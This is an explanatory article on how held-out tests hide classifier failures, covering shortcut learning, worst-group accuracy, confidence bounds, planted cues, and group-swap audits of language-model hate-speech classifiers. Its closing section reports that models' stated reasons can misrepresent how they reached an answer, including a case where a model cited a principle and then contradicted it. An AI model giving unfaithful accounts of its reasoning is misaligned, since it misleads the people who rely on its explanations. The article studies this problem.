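The researchers tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, and the dataset sizes at which networks switched features closely followed the predicted ones, with a correlation of 0.976. Some pictures also carried watermarks that were hard to learn but predicted the label well within the sources used for training. With enough examples, networks switched from using the digits to using the watermarks, which would be useless on pictures from a new source, so more data was not always better. The theory compares rules that use separate features,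 but real networks often blend several, so the exact switching points are unlikely to apply to ordinary photographs.

A preference for simplicity can also be helpful. Many researchers credit it with making networks learn general patterns instead of memorising examples. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared the standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, with a newer one, Muon, on images of digits with a misleading pixel. The standard algorithm did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant feature. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned both features at the same time. The same preference for simplicity helped on one dataset and hurt on the other, and a developer who doesn't know about the pixel cannot tell which kind they have.

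### What an average leaves out

A held-out test can hide failures even when the live cases come from the same source as the test cases. Suppose 100 of a test's 10,000 cases belong to one subgroup, and the classifier gets half of those wrong and all the other cases right. It makes 50 errors, so its accuracy is 99.5%. If it got every case in the subgroup wrong, it would still score 99%.

In general, if a subgroup makes up a share m of the cases, then

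overall error = (1 − m) × error on the rest + m × error on the subgroup

With m at 1%, errors in the subgroup add at most one percentage point to the overall error rate. Suppose a rival classifier is wrong on 0.6% of cases in every group. It scores 99.4%, so a developer who compares averages will reject it in favour of the one that is wrong on half the subgroup. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup the model handles least well, reverses the order, with 99.4% for the rival and 50% for the other classifier.

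A good overall score can hide a high error rate even in a fairly large subgroup. Suppose an auditor approves any system with an overall error rate below 5%, and a system is wrong on 15% of one subgroup's cases and 2% of everyone else's. By deVadoss's formula, the true overall rate stays below 5% as long as the subgroup makes up less than about 23% of cases, so a larger audit would only confirm that the system passes.

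Such gaps can also arise without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that they can occur even when the training data has equal numbers of examples from every group, if one group's examples are more complex for the model to fit.

Splitting the results by group exposes the failure in the 10,000-case example, provided that someone recorded who belongs to the subgroup. Developers often lack this information. They may have each person's age and sex but not their skin tone or first language. Combinations of characteristics are also hard to check, because 20 yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million possible subgroups, most of them with no test cases.

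### How much a run without errors proves

Splitting the results also leaves fewer cases in each part, so a perfect score on the subgroup doesn't rule out errors. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% on the subgroup would have a 37% chance of getting 100 independent cases right.

To find out what a clean run rules out, let p be the true error rate. The chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, we look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

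(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a classifier makes no errors on a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3 divided by the number of test cases. With no errors in 100 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates the exact number as 2,995. One error in 100 cases raises the bound from about 3% to about 4.7%.

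The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age group or sex. The n in the formula is then the number of cases from that subgroup, not from the whole test.

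A tester who samples at random needs about 300,000 cases to get 3,000 from a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population. Deliberately collecting cases from the subgroup, then correcting for the imbalance when calculating the overall average, requires far fewer cases, but the tester has to know beforehand which subgroup to look for.

Checking many groups requires even more cases per group. With a 5% risk of a false assurance for each of 20 groups, the chance that at least one assurance is false can be far above 5%. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, which leaves 0.25% for each. Since ln(0.0025) is about −6, the rule of three's bound of 3/n becomes about 6/n, so 100 clean cases per group support a bound of only about 6%.

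All these figures assume independent cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns against treating pages from one bank statement, or invoices with one supplier's template, as separate trials. The same applies to 3,000 photographs of 30 people. If the classifier tends to get all of a person's photographs right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to 30 cases than to 3,000, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

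Limited samples also weaken comparisons between models, which held-out tests otherwise do best. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that in 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification, the claim to beat earlier models had more than a 5% probability of being false. It adds that this estimate leaves out how much a model's score changes when the same model is trained again with different random numbers. With that variation included, more evidence is needed to show that one model is better.

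### When the test labels share the error

Larger samples and finer splits don't help if the labels themselves are wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, but the records list 40 of those 200 as healthy. The training and test data come from the same records, so they contain the same kind of mistake. If, for simplicity, these 1,000 patients are the test set, we can compare a model that reproduces the records exactly with one that identifies every real case.

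| | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth | Sick patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the records | 100% | 96% | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Model that finds every real case | 96% | 100% | none |

The first model gets a perfect score even though it misses a fifth of the sick patients. The second model scores lower because each of the 40 sick patients it correctly identifies counts as a false positive, so a developer who chooses the model with the higher score will discard the better one.

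A model can learn to reproduce label errors only if they follow a pattern. Suppose the 40 patients all attended a clinic that seldom orders the diagnostic test, and the data include the name of the clinic. The model can then learn that patients with these symptoms count as sick everywhere except at that clinic, and it can get a perfect test score while missing sick patients there. If the 40 errors were scattered at random among similar patients, the model could not predict them. Four out of five such patients would still have the label "sick", so a model with a threshold of 0.5 would tend to label them all sick. Its recorded accuracy would be about 96%, lower than its true accuracy, because random label errors tend to make a good model look worse than it is.

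As with court records of who reoffended, comparing groups does not expose the problem, because a model that copies the records scores 100% both on a group whose records contain errors and on a group whose records are accurate. Testing on more cases from the same records does not help either. By the rule of three, 3,000 cases without a mismatch show with 95% confidence that the model disagrees with the records less than about 0.1% of the time, but they don't show how often the model is wrong.

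The risk is greatest when developers train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for what they want to predict. For example, a health system may use the cost of care to represent illness.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calls a reference label "itself a measurement" and recommends that two people label important items independently and record where they disagree. This catches slips and reveals ambiguous cases, but it misses errors that both people are bound to make, as when two doctors read the same file from a clinic that never ordered the test. To find the 40 missing patients, someone would have to test people recorded as healthy.

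## Experiments with planted and known shortcuts

In most data, nobody knows which shortcuts exist, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier has learned one. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a shortcut or choosing data with a known one. They train a classifier in the usual way, score it on held-out data, and then test it on inputs where the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an experiment with recordings of people speaking in a happy, angry, sad or neutral voice. The researchers added coughs to the happy recordings only, and the classifier's score for recognising "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The coughs made the recordings worse for learning about emotion, but the test score rose because the held-out recordings contained the same coughs.

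### Birds on the wrong background

The classic example of a planted shortcut is Waterbirds, a set of pictures built by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used the outlines supplied with a set of bird photographs to cut out the birds, then pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) appeared on oceans or lakes, and 95% of all other birds appeared in forests. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

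In the test pictures, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, which gave the researchers enough examples of the rare combinations. They averaged the results by weighting the four combinations of bird and background by their shares in the training data, so the average is roughly what an ordinary held-out test would have given.

The table shows their results for a standard image network trained in three ways. The last row is calculated for a rule that uses only the background.

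| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained until it fits every training picture | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Trained with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Training stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Background rule | 95% | 0% |

The network in the first row labelled every training picture correctly, including the waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem either. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures, so a 40% error rate on them would add less than half a percentage point to the overall error.

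When training stopped early, the network scored much like the background rule, which fits the evidence that networks learn the easier feature first. Average accuracy differs by only 3.5 points between the first and third rows, but worst-group accuracy differs by 53 points. A training method that used the group labels reached 86.0% on the worst group, so the pictures contained enough information for a better rule.

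Sagawa and colleagues found similar gaps in two datasets with no planted shortcuts. A network classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs averaged 94.8% accuracy but scored 41.1% on its worst group. Blond men were the rarest combination, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. A language model classifying whether one sentence contradicts another averaged 82.5% and scored 65.7% on its worst group. In its training data, examples containing words such as "never" and "nobody" were usually labelled as contradictions.

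These figures are outdated because they date from 2019 and the image network's design is even older. More recent experiments with sound have produced much larger effects.

### Fake voices with a planted cue

Banks and call centres can use classifiers to decide whether a recorded voice is a real person or a machine-made imitation. In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (2026), Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues altered a standard collection of genuine and fake recordings in five ways, one at a time: compressing recordings to MP3, adding white noise, changing the loudness, blanking out some of the pauses, and applying μ-law encoding, another kind of compression.

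In one set of runs, they altered only the fake recordings in the training data. They then tested the classifier with the alteration on the fakes, as in training (the matched test), and again with it only on the genuine recordings (the reversed test).

The experiments used two classifiers, an older statistical model and a neural network called AASIST, and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing, and a rate near 100% means that the classifier labels almost everything wrong.

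| Alteration | Statistical model, matched | Statistical model, reversed | Neural network, matched | Neural network, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.95% |
| MP3 compression | 0.00% | 97.85% | 0.52% | 36.03% |
| Blanked pauses | 0.57% | 90.53% | 0.56% | 27.06% |
| μ-law encoding | 0.38% | 82.02% | 1.62% | 1.64% |
| Loudness | 7.83% | 9.00% | 1.32% | 9.88% |

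An earlier version of *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) reports that the statistical model had an equal error rate of 7.92% on the unaltered collection. The planted noise cue therefore made a mediocre classifier look perfect on a matched test, though it would have failed on almost any recording where the cue was reversed.

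Noise also makes any recording harder to judge, so Sahidullah and colleagues ran controls. The neural network's error rate was 4.05% when all training and test recordings had noise, and 14.71% when only the test recordings did. Both rates are far below 99.95%, so most of that error came from the link between noise and label in the training data.

Not every planted cue became a shortcut. The neural network made almost no use of μ-law encoding, although the statistical model relied on it heavily. Loudness had a small effect on both models. The effect of a cue also depended on which recordings carried it. When the researchers blanked pauses in the genuine training recordings instead of the fake ones, the neural network's error in the reversed test was 1.90% rather than 27.06%.

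An error rate shows how many recordings end up on the wrong side of the threshold, but not how far their scores moved. To measure this, the researchers fitted a linear model to the scores. Let d be the gap between the average scores of genuine and fake recordings when the cue plays no part, and let β be the shift that the cue causes. The gap is then

d + 2β in the matched test, and d − 2β in the reversed test

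The factor of 2 appears because the cue shifts the scores of genuine and fake recordings in opposite directions. For the statistical model with white noise, d was 0.120 and β was 0.533, measured in standard deviations of the scores. The gap was therefore about 1.19 in the matched test and −0.95 in the reversed one, where fakes got higher scores than genuine voices. For loudness, d was 0.806 and β only 0.002, so the gap stayed at about 0.80. The linear model left much of the variation in scores unexplained, so it is better for comparing cues than for predicting individual scores.

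The same collection of voices also contains a shortcut that nobody planted, because genuine and fake recordings differ in how much silence surrounds the speech. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) added four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of test recordings, which does not change any traces that a speech generator leaves in the voice itself. A weighted measure of one detector's errors rose by a factor of roughly 45 to 67. Padding at the start may have pushed most of the speech out of the four seconds that the detector reads, but padding at the end had an effect of similar size.

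When Rubio and colleagues added training recordings from a newer collection, the link between silence and label became stronger. The makers of that collection had removed the difference in silence from the test recordings but not from the training recordings.

### Equal scores from different random seeds

In these experiments, the shortcut was strong enough that most classifiers used it. D'Amour and colleagues studied underspecification, where the training data doesn't determine which rule a classifier learns. They trained the same image network 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

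They then ran stress tests, sets of inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. Some were copies of the ordinary test pictures with heavy pixelation, altered contrast or blur. They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. The table gives the average accuracy of each group of networks, with the standard deviation in percentage points.

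| Test | 50 smaller networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The smaller networks had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test. On pixelated pictures, their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much, and if the variation follows a bell curve, most of them scored between 15% and 24%. The larger networks did much better on average, but their scores still varied far more on pictures with altered contrast than on the ordinary test.

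The variation in how the 50 copies failed matters more here than the drop in accuracy, because it shows that the training pictures did not force the network to learn one bad rule. The copies learned different rules that led to similar scores on the ordinary test. Two of the smaller networks had almost equal total scores on that test but gave different labels to 16% of the pictures. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, they disagreed on 51%.

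The language experiment used BERT, a language model that learns from a large body of text before developers train it further for a specific task. D'Amour and colleagues ran the first stage five times and the second stage 20 times on each result, producing 100 models. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test, but their scores varied much more on most of the stress tests. In one stress test, sharing many words was no longer a reliable sign that one sentence followed from the other. The correlation between a model's rank on this test and its rank on the standard one was only 0.07. Earlier studies had found that such scores depend on the random seed used in the second stage, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that the seed used in the first stage matters too.

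They also trained 100 models to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy again fell in a narrow range, from 96.0% to 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences that made the right answer clear, and measured how closely each model's tendency to link "she" with an occupation followed the share of women who work in it. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while a model unaffected by the stereotype would score about zero. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different types of system. Changing the random seed therefore affected stereotyping about as much as changing the design, and the ordinary test score was almost no help in choosing the less stereotyped models.

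### Whether better test scores carry over to new data

Despite these results, a large body of evidence suggests that held-out tests are a useful guide to performance beyond the training collection. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and scored each on a held-out test and on data from a different source. When they plotted one score against the other on a suitably stretched scale, the models often fell close to a straight line.

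R², the measure of fit, is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a later reconstruction of its test set, R² was 0.996. For 162 models of satellite images, tested on pictures from later years, it was 0.984. The fit was looser for photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, at 0.881 for networks first trained on other pictures and 0.536 for networks without that training.

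Models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but their ranking carried over. This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' results, because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, while the 50 networks with different seeds scored within a fraction of a point of each other. Even when the trend across a wide range of scores is strong, models with nearly equal scores can still differ on new data.

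Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the held-out test scored from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher test scores do worse on new data.

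Some researchers took the straight line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice, reasoning that models that got their higher test scores by using shortcuts should do worse wherever the shortcuts fail. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the line often results from averaging. A new collection may contain many examples on which the better models do worse, and others on which they do so much better that the average still rises.

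To find such examples, they developed a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each collection and recorded which models labelled each new example correctly. They then searched for a subset of a given size S on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with the held-out score. The search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to minimise

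correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size, and λ determines how strictly. Salaudeen and colleagues counted the relation as reversed when the correlation was below −0.3. The table shows the largest reversed subsets they report.

| New data | Number of examples | Share in the largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 6% |
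| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 25% |
| Tissue images from one new hospital | 129,838 | 25% |
| Photographs from a different collection | 2,656 | 30% |
| Tissue images from another new hospital | 146,722 | 40% |
| Online comments about different groups | 52,823 | 50% |
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 75% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole collection and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images. Suppose one model is two points worse than another on three-quarters of the images and 14 points better on the rest. It is then two points better overall, so a developer who sees only the average has no reason to reject it.

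The model with the best average can be the worst on a subset containing 6% to 75% of the new cases in these collections. But a correlation of −0.3 is a mild tendency, and the best model on average will often not be the worst on the subset. Correlations also do not show how many points of accuracy separate the models, which matters more to a patient than their order.

### Whether the search creates the reversal

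A method that searches for reversals, meaning subsets where a weaker model beats a stronger one, will tend to find them even if neither model has learned a shortcut. Suppose one model is right on 80% of examples and another on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The weaker model is right and the stronger one wrong on 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, of the examples. On that subset, the weaker model scores 100% and the stronger one scores zero.

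Reversing a general trend across thousands of models is harder, but a search through tens of thousands of examples could still find some that reverse it only because of quirks in those models. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore chose the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. A reversal that depended only on such quirks should have disappeared in the second set, but the reversal remained, although it was weaker when the two sets had entirely different designs.

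Other checks make chance an unlikely explanation. The positive relation also held in random subsets. Rank correlations gave similar results, so the relation did not depend on a few unusual models. The method chose subsets of different sizes independently, and these overlapped more than chance would predict.

Wrong labels could also be a cause, because a better model would give the true answer more often and be marked wrong for it. To check this, the researchers selected the examples that the most models got wrong. The correlation on those was close to zero, so difficult or mislabelled examples probably do not explain most of the effect.

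These checks are good evidence that the reversal is a stable property of how such models treat those particular examples, but weaker evidence that shortcuts cause it. All the checks change the models or the selection method, and none tests the reversal on new examples. Such a test would require a description of the subset that also applies to new data. In the X-rays, one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full collection, a difference too small to identify the subset. For ordinary photographs, the researchers generated descriptions such as "extreme weather conditions" by computer, but found them unreliable.

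The strongest hint of a learned shortcut comes from vision-language models that were not specifically trained on the source collections. For these models, the relation stayed positive on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00, as we would expect if training on the source collection produces the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this does not prove such models are robust, because their earlier training may have included these public collections.

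Both findings can be true. A developer who chooses the model with the best held-out score will usually raise average accuracy in a new place, but may lower accuracy for a large group of cases that nobody has identified.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from collections so large and varied that nobody can list all the shortcuts they contain. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for shortcuts by examining a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then judged that 1,717 of these errors might be due to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, a person's umbrella can lead a model to answer that it is raining, even though the picture shows bright sunshine.

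To check each suspected cue, the researchers generated ten pictures with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question if at least one of three models scored 30 or more percentage points lower with the cue than without it. The resulting test, SpuriVerse, has 124 of the original questions and 1,240 generated pictures that contain the cues.

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
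|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models in the study scored below random guessing on the original questions. This is partly because of how the questions were chosen, since GPT-4o had already answered every one of them incorrectly. GPT-4o has one of the lowest scores on them but one of the highest on the generated pictures. The scores of models that weren't used to choose the questions, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are more informative. They were also below random guessing, so these models must often have chosen the same wrong answers.

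The gap between these questions and ordinary ones overstates the effect of the cues, because Yang and colleagues filtered these questions for large effects and picked the ordinary ones at random, without matching them for difficulty. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 handle such pictures.

Further training on generated pictures with misleading cues raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues it had not seen before, but its overall performance fell. The researchers suggest that some of the models' ordinary accuracy comes from such cues, which is plausible because a cue such as an umbrella is usually a reliable sign of rain.

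### How common natural shortcuts are

Researchers have to use unaltered data to measure how often shortcuts occur naturally, because in a planted-shortcut experiment the experimenter adds the shortcut and decides how strong it is. The background matched the bird in 95% of the Waterbirds training pictures, and the noise matched the label in every altered training recording.

One study found that a classifier could detect Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings in one collection. *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) then examined five more collections of clinical speech, which are used to train classifiers to detect depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and dysarthria, a disorder that affects the muscles used in speech. Classifiers given only the silence often did as well as those given the full recordings, or better. Some of the silence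 may carry real signs of illness, such as unusual breathing, but differences in rooms or microphones are an obvious alternative explanation.

Sahidullah and colleagues found another natural cue in a system that judges whether two recordings are of the same person. They kept the system and the collection of voices the same and changed only the choice of test pairs. The equal error rate was 0.11% when matching pairs came from the same recording session and non-matching pairs differed in gender and country. It was 2.63% when matching pairs came from different sessions and non-matching pairs shared gender and country.

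But researchers usually examine collections in which they already suspect a problem, so we cannot estimate a rate from such cases. SpuriVerse allows a rough count because it started from a broader set of questions. Human reviewers attributed 194 of GPT-4o's 11,225 errors, or 1.7%, to a misleading cue. The true share is probably higher, because they reviewed only errors that GPT-4o itself had flagged. The count also leaves out every question that GPT-4o answered correctly by relying on a cue, and a shortcut that works in most of the data will produce far more correct answers than errors.

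## Text classifiers tested by changing only the group named

Researchers can plant a cue only if they control the training data, and outsiders don't control a commercial language model's training data. But they can choose its inputs, so an auditor can send the model two sentences that differ only in the group they name and see whether the answer changes.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

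A language model normally produces free text, but a developer can make it a classifier with a prompt that names the task, lists the allowed labels and includes the text to classify. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which names the task as hate speech, allows the labels "hateful" and "non-hateful", and asks for a fixed-format reply with a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief reason. The developer does not have to train the model on labelled examples for the task, so unless the prompt defines hate speech, the answers depend on what the model has already learned about the term.

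*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which some models, such as Flan-T5, labelled too little text as abusive, while others, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too much.

A program usually checks each reply before anyone uses it. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied 3,997 replies from nine models in a common setup, where the program sends a reply in the wrong format back to the model with an error message, up to three times. The program checks only the format, so it accepts a wrong label if the format is correct.

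Forcing the model to choose from the list doesn't help with this either. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, says that replies will contain only allowed labels but "can still contain mistakes". It adds that an input unrelated to the task can lead the model to fill the required fields with invented values, which is the toaster problem with text instead of pictures.

### Keeping the sentence and swapping the group

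*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of hate-speech sentences for such matched-input audits, also called counterfactual audits. It fills templates such as "I hate [group]" with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. It also includes harmless sentences that resemble the hateful ones, such as "I love [group]".

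Five trained annotators labelled every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped that sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 test cases.

One of the tested classifiers, a version of BERT trained on labelled tweets, was right on 34.9% of the templated sentences about women and on 69% to 74% of those about each other group. The same design trained on a different set of tweets was right on 52.3% of the sentences about women but only 37.1% of those about disabled people, so the training data affected which group it classified least accurately.

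SiftNinja, a commercial service, correctly classified between 23% and 28% of the sentences for each group. It treated the groups almost equally because it labelled nearly everything non-hateful. It would do well in a matched-input audit that looks only at differences between groups.

### Calculating excess error

Wang and Song measure how much worse a classifier does on one group than on the others, within the same templates:

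excess error for a group = average over templates of (error on that group − average error on the other six groups)

In symbols, let e(t, g) be 1 if the classifier is wrong when template t names group g, and 0 if it is right. With n templates, the excess error for group g is

Δ(g) = (1/n) × Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) × Σₕ e(t, h) ]

where h runs over the other six groups.

Suppose a classifier is tested on the hateful template "I really can't stand [group] like you" with seven groups, and it misses only the versions about women and immigrants. For women, the error is 1 and the average error over the other six groups is 1/6, so the excess is about 0.83. The excess for immigrants is the same. For each of the remaining five groups, the error is 0 and the average over the other six is 2/6, so the excess is about −0.33.

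The seven figures always add up to zero, because the formula measures how errors are distributed, not how many there are. A classifier that missed all seven versions would have an excess of zero for every group, so readers also need an ordinary accuracy figure.

### High accuracy and a gap for women

Wang and Song found 421 HateCheck templates that are identical for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 non-hateful. In September 2026 they ran four language models from Chinese developers on all of HateCheck. The table shows each model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences. It also shows the excess false negative rate for women, with 95% confidence intervals, and the share of hateful templates in which the label changed with the group.

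| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women (points) | Templates where the label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 0.9% |

Hy4's miss rate for hateful statements was 8.3 points higher for women than for the average other group, or about 27 more misses over 325 templates. These misses barely lower its balanced accuracy because statements about women are a small part of the test. A developer who chose by accuracy would take DeepSeek over MiniMax, even though DeepSeek has the second-largest gap and MiniMax has almost none. Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for immigrants.

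Some of the missed sentences can be read differently depending on the group named. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that Muslim" draws attention to the person's religion. This might explain why GLM gave the label "non-hateful" to a threat to murder "that woman" but not to the same threat against "that trans person". It can't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening" but caught the same sentence about every other group. HateCheck's annotators had also accepted all of these sentences as hateful.

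The models differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GLM scored 0.925 and DeepSeek 0.904, but MiniMax scored only 0.778. MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its wrong answers. Average confidence in wrong answers did not differ systematically between groups, and Wang and Song conclude that a confidence cut-off would not close the gap for women.

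These four models may not represent others, and Wang and Song tested no Western models. Short templates are also simpler than most real posts. HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their measured accuracy.

### Adding a definition

The gap could have arisen because the prompt didn't specify which groups were protected. Wang and Song therefore added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, and reran the templates.

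With the definition, the excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither change was statistically significant, although the intervals include improvements of up to about four points.

It also made Hy4 worse on immigrants, whose excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition covers "national or ethnic origin" but does not mention immigration status. Hy4 now missed 13 statements that it had caught before, and its stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. A developer who checked only the results for women would have thought the new prompt was a small improvement.

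### Over-flagging that came from the test

Before matching, the models also seemed to over-flag non-hateful sentences about some groups. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, its excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 7.8). Most of the other apparent differences also largely disappeared.

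The differences between groups in the raw comparison came mostly from which sentences the test includes. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. These are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. Of GLM's 13 false positives on sentences about Black people, 8 contained one. The raw comparison therefore mixed the effect of naming a group with the effect of harder sentences.

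Those 8 answers are still wrong, and they still harm the people who write such sentences. Matching only shows that the slur caused the errors, not the mere mention of Black people. With only 96 non-hateful templates, one extra error moves a group's rate by about one percentage point, so the audit could easily have missed small differences.

### What the models' reasons are worth

Each reply also contained a reason. Hy4's reason for passing "I really can't stand women like you" was that it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When the sentence named trans people instead, Hy4 labeled it "hateful" and described it as aversion to a group.

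Wang and Song searched for this contrast in every template where a model missed the statement about women but caught the same statement about other groups. They found it in 22 of 30 templates for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM. They used automatic text patterns instead of human readers. As described, the patterns count "toward a woman" as a sign of a personal reason but include no equivalent phrase for Muslims or immigrants, which may have inflated the counts somewhat.

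The models' other answers don't fit a rule that personal abuse is not hate speech. All four models wrongly labelled the same 26 HateCheck cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage", which they labelled hateful although it names no group.

The reason a model gives for a label is more text from the same model, and it may not describe how the model reached the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation through the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the label.

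The reasons a model gives for an answer do carry some information about how it will answer similar cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The explanations provided between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in these predictions. An increase in accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, would be a quarter of the possible improvement.

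But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle and again killed the men.

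In the income data, education and occupation were more likely than sex and race to produce misleading explanations, so the problem does not seem to be mainly one of hidden social bias. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that prompting can make explanations look more convincing without making them more faithful, so better prompts are not a reliable fix.

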